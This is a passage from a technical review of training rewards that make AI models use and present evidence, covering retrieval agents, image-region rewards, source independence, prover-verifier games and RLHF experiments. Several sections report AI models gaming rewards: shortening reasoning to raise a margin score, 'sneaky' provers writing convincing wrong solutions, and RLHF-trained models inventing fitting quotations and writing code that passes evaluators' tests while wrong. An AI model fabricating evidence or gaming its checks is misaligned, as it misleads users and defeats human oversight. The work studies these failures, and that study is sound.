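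Unlike a closed-book baseline, b does not cancel out in group-relative training, because it changes how searching compares with answering directly. But if every attempt in a group includes one search and a right answer, only d affects which attempts training favours.

The table shows results on Natural Questions for Qwen2.5-3B. For the third column, Cheng and colleagues took questions that the agent had answered correctly after searching, replaced the fact that contained the answer, and counted how often the agent still gave its original answer.

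| Training | Right answers (%) | Unmoved by the altered fact (%) | Searches per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, prompted to search | 25.0 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Search-R1 (right answers) | 35.2 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 as judge of the evidence | 40.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Search-G1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Search-G1 had the highest accuracy, but the best of the ten rival training methods reached 43.7%, and a difference that small could be chance. More surprisingly, the third column shows that the agent followed the altered document about 95% of the time even when training rewarded only right answers. So for a small model on these questions, ignoring the retrieved text was a minor problem to begin with. The 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 ignored it slightly less often, at 4.6%, although a larger model with more stored knowledge might be expected to ignore it more.

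Results from removing parts of the reward support the same conclusion. On a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, the 3-billion-parameter agent got 36.8% right with the full reward, 35.4% without the reliance term and 33.8% without the penalty for repeated searches. Without the reliance term, a score for how well answers respond to altered facts fell much more, from 0.97 to 0.80. Rewarding reliance made the agent depend more on its documents without making it much more accurate.

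An answer can also rely on poor evidence. Human assessors, who saw neither predictor, found that the documents supported 84% of the right answers Search-G1 gave after searching. About one in six therefore lacked support, even though training had rewarded reliance on the evidence. On 600 shared questions, 36.0% of Search-G1's answers were both right and supported, compared with 35.5% for the agent trained with rewards from GPT-5. The main advantage of Search-G1's reward over a judge is that scoring each attempt takes less computation.

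The test has two technical weaknesses. If the agent has copied a fact from a document into its reasoning, deleting the document doesn't change the answer. Cheng and colleagues checked this by deleting the reasoning too, and the results agreed with the original test at least 93% of the time. They also acknowledge that deletion can change an answer merely because a transcript with missing documents is unusual input for the model.

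The predictors also go out of date. By update 150, the original reliance predictor for the 3-billion-parameter agent had an AUC of 0.59. (AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is chance level.) Retraining the predictors every 25 updates kept it at 0.88. For closed-book sufficiency, the AUC was 0.48 without retraining and 0.79 with it. A test of whether a model needs or uses evidence holds only for the version of the model that was tested.

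### Altering one region of an image

Removing a whole image reveals whether a model uses it, but not whether the model looks at the right part. *Evidence-RL* (2026) therefore compares regions. For each answer that the model gives during training:

1. The program takes the box around an object mentioned in the question as the target region.
2. It replaces the model's internal features for that region with the average of the neighbouring features, and measures how far the log-probability of the model's own answer drops.
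3. It does the same with three other regions of the same size that hardly overlap the target.
4. It computes a margin, m = tanh[(target drop − mean of the other drops) / their standard deviation], which lies between −1 and 1.

The comparison regions show how much the answer changes when any part of the image is damaged. A positive margin means that the target region mattered more than that. The reward is

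correctness × ½[1 + tanh(m/0.2)] + 0.1 × m.

The factor that multiplies correctness is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.88 at m = 0.2 and 0.12 at m = −0.2, so modest differences in m have a large effect. In one example, two attempts give the correct answer that an unusual car has four wheels. One is based on the assumption that cars have four wheels, and its reward is 0.11. The other is based on a count of one wheel in front, two behind and a spare, and its reward is 0.78.

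One reason for adding the margin is that correctness alone often fails to distinguish between attempts. In one diagnostic, 94.9% of groups had no variation in reward when only correctness counted, compared with 3.5% when the margin was included. Another table in the paper gives 0% for correctness alone, perhaps because it scores correctness by probability instead of as right or wrong, so the 94.9% figure may apply only to the first diagnostic. Random numbers would break ties just as well, so the margin is useful only if it reflects the relevant part of the image.

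Damage to the target region tends to lower the answer's probability more than damage elsewhere, but this is only a weak signal for any single answer. The average margin was 0.27 with the intended box and 0.02 with the box of a random object. Damage to the target region had the larger effect 63% of the time on counting questions, and only 55% of the time on questions about whether an object was present. With a blank image, the counting figure fell to 40%, so the signal does come from the picture. The boxes come from human annotations of objects, and the object in the box isn't always what decides the answer.

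Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%. The average rose by 1.3 points for the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B and by 11.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, though the last figure may be too high. On one benchmark, the paper lists Qwen3.5-9B at 46.44% before training, exactly the same score as the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and at 72.9% after training on correctness alone. If the 46.44% is a copying error, about three points of the 11.3-point gain disappear.

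The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2% when trained on correctness alone and 73.8% when the reward also included the margin, with the same data and number of training steps. Over four points of that difference come from one benchmark, MMMU, where correctness-only training lowered the model's score from 66.2% to 36.0%. The margin may have helped largely by keeping training stable.

The test also gives the model a new way to raise its reward, which is to shorten its reasoning. When the program averaged the margin over the whole chain of reasoning, the model cut its reasoning on counting questions to under four tokens and kept only words about the visible object. *Evidence-RL* therefore applies the margin only to the final answer.

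Rewarding dependence on evidence can also make a model less likely to use its existing knowledge. Some questions in the science benchmark, such as whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces, come with a blank image. The untrained model chose 20 tons. The trained model replied that it could not tell from the image, which *Evidence-RL* presents as the intended behaviour. That reply is sensible if the user wants a description of the image, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much a cement truck weighs.

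### Several documents with one origin

A right answer that depends on real, relevant documents can still have weaker support than it seems. Suppose three web pages say that the Iron Bridge opened in 1781. Assume that only two years are possible, both are equally likely beforehand, and each page is right 80% of the time. If the pages are independent, 1781 is over 98% likely. If two of them copied the third, it is only 80% likely. The answer and the reward are the same in both cases. Deleting the pages to see whether the answer changes doesn't reveal the copying either, since the answer may depend entirely on the copied text.

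*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) audited 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check of the final answer. In a third of them, several pages cited for the key claim traced back to a single origin. In another 12.5%, the sources disagreed and the answer didn't mention it.

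They judge each answer by asking up to six questions in order:

1. Does the key claim cite a real and relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited documents support it?
3. Do those documents trace back to at least two independent origins?
4. If the sources conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer state the consensus without exaggerating or understating it or, if there is a conflict, say which source takes which side?
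6. If there is a conflict, does the answer weigh the sources' authority, dates and internal consistency?

The answer's label is the number of the first question it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. This is a strict standard for simple facts. One parish record may be enough to establish when a bridge opened, but an answer that cites only that record gets a label of 2. A low label means limited corroboration rather than a bad answer. The audit covers only one company's product.

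Zhao and colleagues also turned the questions into a reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to apply them, using answers rewritten to fail at particular points because real answers contained too few examples for the later questions. On 1,160 test cases, the model gave exactly the right label 83.9% of the time, up from 38.3% before training. They then used this model to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed sets of retrieved documents, with no reward for being right. An independent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after this training.

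| Label from the independent judge | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2: fewer than two supporting citations | 45 | 5 |
| 3: several citations, one origin | 24 | 34 |
| 4: conflict not acknowledged | 12 | 21 |
| 5 or 6: weak handling of consensus or conflict | 14 | 30 |
| 7: passes everything | 5 | 10 |

The average label rose from 2.8 to 4.2. Much of the improvement came from citing sources at all. Among answers that cited at least two supporting documents, the share whose sources were independent rose only from 57% to 65%. Part of the remaining problem is the retrieved documents. If every page on a topic copies the same original, an answer can't honestly get past the third question unless a better search finds an independent source.

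## Does evidence that convinces one model help other models and people?

Evidence that convinces the answering model used in training usually convinces other models too. In one experiment, people found it about as convincing as evidence picked by human annotators. But convincing readers doesn't always help them, because a passage often contains material that makes a wrong answer look right. The experiments with people date from 2019 and 2024 and used models much weaker than current ones, so they show more about what each kind of reward encourages than about how persuasive a current model would be.

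### An evidence model for every answer

In 2019, Perez and colleagues tested evidence for assigned answers on RACE, a set of English reading exams for Chinese students with four options per question. Each option had an evidence model working for it, which looked for the sentence in the passage that best supported that option. For option i, it picked the sentence s that maximised

p(i | s, question, options),

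which is the answering model's probability for option i when it reads s instead of the whole passage. To pick several sentences, the evidence model added them one at a time and kept the earlier ones.

The *search* version chose a sentence by trying every one on the answering model and keeping the best. The *prediction* version learned from the answering model's outputs on the training passages, then chose the sentence it predicted would work best, without running the answering model again. The answering model was BERT-base, an early language model that got 65.4% of the questions right with full passages.

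Perez and colleagues then showed people a question, its options and one sentence, and asked them to choose an answer. They collected five answers for each option in 100 questions. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the option that the sentence supported.

| How the sentence was picked | All options | Right option | Wrong options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sentence shown | 25.0 | 52.5 | 15.8 |
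| Search | 38.4 | 68.4 | 28.4 |
| Prediction | 42.0 | 74.6 | 31.1 |
| Human annotators | 41.6 | 75.1 | 30.4 |

The prediction version's sentences convinced people as often as the annotators' sentences did. This is strong evidence that the prediction version had learned something more general than how one model behaves.

The first column measures how often people chose the option a sentence supported, whether or not that option was right. Three of the four options are wrong, so readers who always answered correctly would choose the supported option only 25% of the time. People picked the right answer 52.5% of the time from the question and options alone. A sentence supporting the right option raised this by 22 points, while a sentence supporting a wrong option nearly doubled the share of people who chose that option. The annotators' sentences had much the same effect, so the problem isn't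 specific to machines. Teachers had written the wrong options to be plausible, and a single sentence out of context can reasonably support one of them.

### Why predicting the answering model beat querying it

Sentences chosen by prediction convinced people 3.6 points more often than sentences chosen by search. This is surprising because prediction only estimates the answering model's reaction, which search measures exactly.

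Perez and colleagues suspect that search sometimes finds *adversarial* sentences, which sway the answering model for reasons that make no sense to a person. In a passage about a Chinese tower once called South Tower, search found sentences that made the answering model choose two of the wrong names, although neither sentence supports the name it led the model to choose. A network that predicts the answering model's reactions will usually fail to predict these effects, so it picks a more ordinary sentence. The predictions were also most accurate for sentences with a large effect on the answering model, and those sentences tended to convince people too.

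This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The comparison used only 100 questions. The difference also disappeared on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, where search scored 50.5% and prediction 50.0%. Perez and colleagues attribute this to DREAM's much smaller training set, which gave the prediction version less to learn from.

Most of the systems in the earlier sections are closer to prediction than to search, because the evidence model receives the answering model's outputs only during training. This protects against one-off oddities in new material if Perez and colleagues are right, but the evidence model can still learn a quirk that recurs often enough in training.

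### What a held-out answering model can show

Testing evidence on a held-out answering model helps to detect whether it relies on quirks of the model used in training. Perez and colleagues tried their sentences on several answering models, from simple word-matching programs to a larger version of BERT. When the sentences came from the best evidence models that used prediction rather than search, the other answering models chose the supported option over 46% of the time, compared with 25% without evidence. But every evidence model was most convincing to the answering model it had targeted, especially when it used search. Some of its success was therefore specific to that model, so testing on the training model alone would overstate how good the evidence was.

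The searchers in s3 and QAgent have passed similar tests, as have some video frame selectors. But these tests can miss flaws that models share, such as a tendency to copy a stated answer.

Several held-out models are not necessarily independent checks either. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave four weaker models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and asked them to answer immediately. When the researchers stopped as soon as two of the weaker models gave the same answer, the accuracy of the agreed answers was 27 points below the stronger model's own. Waiting for all four to agree still left a gap of 12 points, so models that read the same incomplete text often make the same mistake. Accuracy matched the stronger model's only when all four had to agree at two successive lengths, and by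 then the text already contained the correct answer 92% of the time.

### Passing reasoning from one model to another

Cheng and colleagues designed the experiment to find out why one model's reasoning helps another. They used three stronger models, which solved 70% to 84% of the AIME problems, and four weaker ones, which solved 16% to 46%. When given the stronger models' complete reasoning, the weaker models came within 0.2 points of the stronger models' accuracy on average.

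This could mean that the weaker models followed the reasoning or just copied the answer at the end. To find out which, Cheng and colleagues cut each piece of reasoning into ten parts and gave the weaker model the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one condition the weaker model had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first.

When the weaker model had to answer immediately, 94.5% of its first successes came at or after the point where the correct answer appeared in the text, but when it could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. Both figures cover only problems that the stronger model solved and the weaker model eventually answered correctly.

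The 88.1% overstates how much the reasoning helped, because it includes problems that the weaker model could solve alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore also looked at problems it couldn't solve alone, and found 494 cases in which partial reasoning led it to the right answer before that answer appeared. If they used all 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, as their percentages suggest, there were 1,080 combinations of a problem, a stronger model and a weaker one. The weaker model would have failed alone in about 700 of these, so reasoning without the answer was enough in roughly 70% of those 700. Even this figure is somewhat too high, since each new portion of text gave the weaker model another chance to succeed by luck.

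In about half of the 494 examples, the partial reasoning helped by setting out an approach, such as a useful way to split the problem into cases. In nearly all the others, it helped by making concrete progress, such as deriving an equation. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked.

Leakage mattered less on other kinds of question. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that relies heavily on knowledge, 64% of first successes came before the answer appeared even when the weaker model had to answer immediately, probably because it could draw on its own knowledge. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answer fills in a grid, models that had to answer immediately first succeeded when the text contained 83% of the correct entries on average, while models that could continue reasoning needed only 38%.

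These findings support the earlier concern that a likelihood reward gives too little credit to evidence that helps only after further reasoning. On problems like those in AIME, such a reward would mostly favour reasoning that states the answer. One remedy is to let the answering model reason first. Another is to cut the evidence off just before the answer first appears, which would remove an explicit answer instead of penalising it.

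### Does the ranking survive without the answer?

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a similar method to compare the reasoning of 12 models on maths, science and logic questions. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each piece of reasoning and let them continue it. A reasoning model's score, its *transfer utility*, is the small models' average accuracy over all these lengths, so it is higher when the reasoning starts helping early.

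A model that wrote the answer in its first sentence would also get a high score, so Roytburg and colleagues calculated a second score using only portions that stopped before the correct answer first appeared. The two scores ranked the 12 models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84. Revealing the answer therefore doesn't explain most of the differences between the models.

But the correlation doesn't show how much of the help remains when the answer is removed, because it would be just as high if removing the answer halved every model's score. The AIME estimate of 70% measures this more directly, although it covers only one kind of problem and relies on an assumption about the number of problems.

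The ranking also changed little when a different small model read the reasoning. The average correlation between the two small models' rankings was 0.90, and a third, somewhat stronger model's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.80 to 0.96. So if one evidence model clearly helps a held-out answering model more than another does, a different held-out model will probably rank the two evidence models the same way.

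Roytburg and colleagues also report, on weak evidence, that the most accurate models write some of the least helpful reasoning. If true, this would suggest that training for right answers makes reasoning harder for others to use. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th of 12 in transfer utility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and came first in transfer utility. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the correlation between the overall ranks in their main table is only about −0.17. With 12 models, correlations this small could easily be due to chance.

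### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

In all these experiments, the second model uses the evidence to answer a question. It can instead check whether a finished solution is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They aimed for *legibility*, which they measured by how well people could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

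A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that look correct. A much smaller *verifier* scores how likely each solution is to be right. Training alternates between two stages:

1. A new verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using the prover's solutions from all earlier rounds.
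2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to raise the verifier's score in both roles.

Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the prover's other solutions to the same problem in the same role. The helpful role's reward is

- V if V is positive and the answer is right
- −V if V is positive and the answer is wrong
- −1 if V is zero or negative.

The sneaky role has the same reward with right and wrong swapped. In the helpful role, a wrong solution with an above-average score gets a larger penalty the more convincing it is. The third line penalises even correct solutions if they don't convince the verifier. A reward that put correctness first made training less stable.

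To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only to get right answers became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. The contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions over successive rounds of prover-verifier training. By the end, those solutions were as legible as the starting model's and were right much more often, though less often than those of the prover trained only to get right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

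The sneaky solutions also fooled the contractors more often as training went on, although that test was a pilot with design flaws. Both results suggest that a small model can stand in for a hurried person to some extent. But the experiments cover only school maths, and the contractors had only 45 seconds to check a solution.

The verifier's size mattered much as an answering model's sensitivity does. Training worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation, but was unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

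This reward differs from rewarding a second model's correct answer because that model can copy a leaked answer, while a verifier has to judge whether the prover's answer is right. This protection depends on the verifier being unable to solve the problem itself. If it can, it may accept any solution that ends in the right answer, however unreadable. This could be one reason the large verifier did badly. Kirchner and colleagues suggest another, that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself.

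Another pilot used only the verifier's score as the reward, without the two roles or any check of the answer. The verifiers became harder to fool, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly between rounds. This pilot was also flawed, so it is only weak evidence that the prover needs more than a reward for being convincing.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn that reasoning into a readable proof. The second model would be an evidence model whose reward comes from a verifier.

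Roytburg and colleagues, who build on this work, tested whether reasoning that helps a weak model answer is also easier for a weak model to check. They had small models look for the wrong solutions among right and wrong ones. On maths problems, the small models' warnings were much more reliable for reasoning models with high transfer utility, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 for one of the small models. On logic questions the warnings were also more reliable, but the small model didn't find more of the errors. On graduate-level science questions the relationship disappeared after accounting for length, perhaps because the small models lacked the scientific knowledge to recognise a false claim. The study did not test people, so it doesn't show whether high transfer utility makes reasoning easier for a person to follow.

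### Training for human approval

If the goal is to help people, it might seem better to reward evidence that people accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that this can make wrong answers more convincing without making right ones more common. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually trains a reward model to imitate people's judgements and then trains another model to score well on it.)

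The experiments used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. One reward model for this task was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

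Wen and colleagues asked people to judge the models' outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for the reading task and ten for the programming task, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training (%) | Wrong outputs accepted after training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
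| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the first reward, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators' comments help explain the result. Before training, the reading model invented quotations and statistics, but they were often irrelevant or contradicted its answer. After training, the invented evidence fitted its answer, and the model was better at picking real quotations that seemed to support a false answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even when the code was wrong.

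Three minutes is far too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so the experiment shows how evaluators perform when hurried. With more time, they would probably have caught some of the invented quotations. But much of the human feedback used to train models also comes from people who spend little time on each response.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions with a reward for outputs that were actually correct. Correctness rose, and acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than with approval-based rewards. But the reading model's arguments did not become more helpful. The reward did not depend on them, so they were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

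Rewarding a second model's correct answer falls between these two. The evidence has to convince a reader, as with human approval, but a convincing case for a false answer earns nothing. This removes the most direct incentive to mislead, but not all of it. Suppose the evidence model knows the answer to 80% of questions, and the answering model alone would be right on 40%. Evidence that always convinces the answering model earns the reward 80% of the time, compared with 40% for evidence it ignores. Training therefore favours convincing evidence, including on the 20% of questions where the evidence model is wrong. Overall accuracy doubles, but the answering model is now misled on some questions it would have answered correctly alone.

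The evidence model would do even better if it sounded unsure when it probably knows less than the reader. An answer-based reward can train it to do this, but only on questions where the answering model would otherwise be right more often than the evidence model. The prover-verifier reward goes further by penalizing wrong solutions more when they are more convincing.

### Competing evidence or a single source

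Readers are harder to mislead if they also see evidence for the other answers. Perez and colleagues tested this by having the evidence models for all the options select sentences, each taking into account what the others had picked. People answered from the combined selection, which on RACE averaged 3.3 sentences, compared with 18.2 in the full passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on RACE and DREAM.

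| What people read | RACE | DREAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and options only | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7 | 79.1 |
| Competing evidence, word matching | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| Competing evidence, search with BERT-base | 69.9 | 83.8 |
| Competing evidence, search with BERT-large | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| Competing evidence, prediction | 71.6 | 77.8 |
| Sentences picked by people | 73.5 | 82.3 |
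| Full passage | 82.3 | 93.0 |

On RACE, the best competing evidence gave people about 70% of the benefit of the full passage with less than a fifth of the sentences. A simple program selected this evidence by choosing the sentence most similar to each answer option. Choosing sentences similar to the question, without competition, was only 3.5 points worse, a difference that could be chance with 100 questions. The table is good evidence that people can answer from a short selection, but it only weakly supports the idea that competition improves the selection.

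More persuasive evidence models did not always lead to more right answers. On DREAM, search with BERT-large was the most convincing method when people saw one sentence at a time, but its combined evidence led to fewer right answers than search with BERT-base. Perez and colleagues note that BERT-large was better at supporting wrong options and worse at supporting right ones. Competition helps only to the extent that true answers are easier to support than false ones.

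The case for competition is stronger when the alternative is a single source that may be wrong. In the RACE results, 74.6% of people answered correctly when they saw one predicted sentence for the right option. When they saw one for a wrong option, 31.1% chose that option. If the sentence drew people from the other three options in proportion to their popularity, about 43% still answered correctly, fewer than with no sentence. By this rough calculation, a single source would have to support the right option about 90% of the time to match the 71.6% accuracy that people achieved with competing evidence from the same method. BERT-base, the answering model that supplied the training signal, was right only 65.4% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours competition because people who saw competing evidence also read more sentences.

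Experiments with *debate*, in which two people or models argue for different answers, have had mixed results. According to Kirchner and colleagues' summary, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that human debates did not make hurried judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that models trained only to persuade could still help human judges who were not experts.

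Competing evidence requires rewarding each evidence model for an assigned answer, because each option needs a model that supports it. One advantage is that a bare claim such as "the answer is B" carries no information when every evidence model could make the same claim for its own option. But the method needs a list of plausible answers, which open questions don't provide. In early tests by Perez and colleagues on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from the passage, evidence models learned to convince the answering model only when they supported the correct phrase.

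Rewarding assigned answers also trains models to make false answers convincing, so showing their evidence without the competing evidence is risky. If readers will see only one set of evidence and the training questions have known answers, rewarding the correct answer is safer. Prover-verifier training has some advantages of both methods, because the verifier learns from convincing false solutions while the user sees only solutions from the helpful role.
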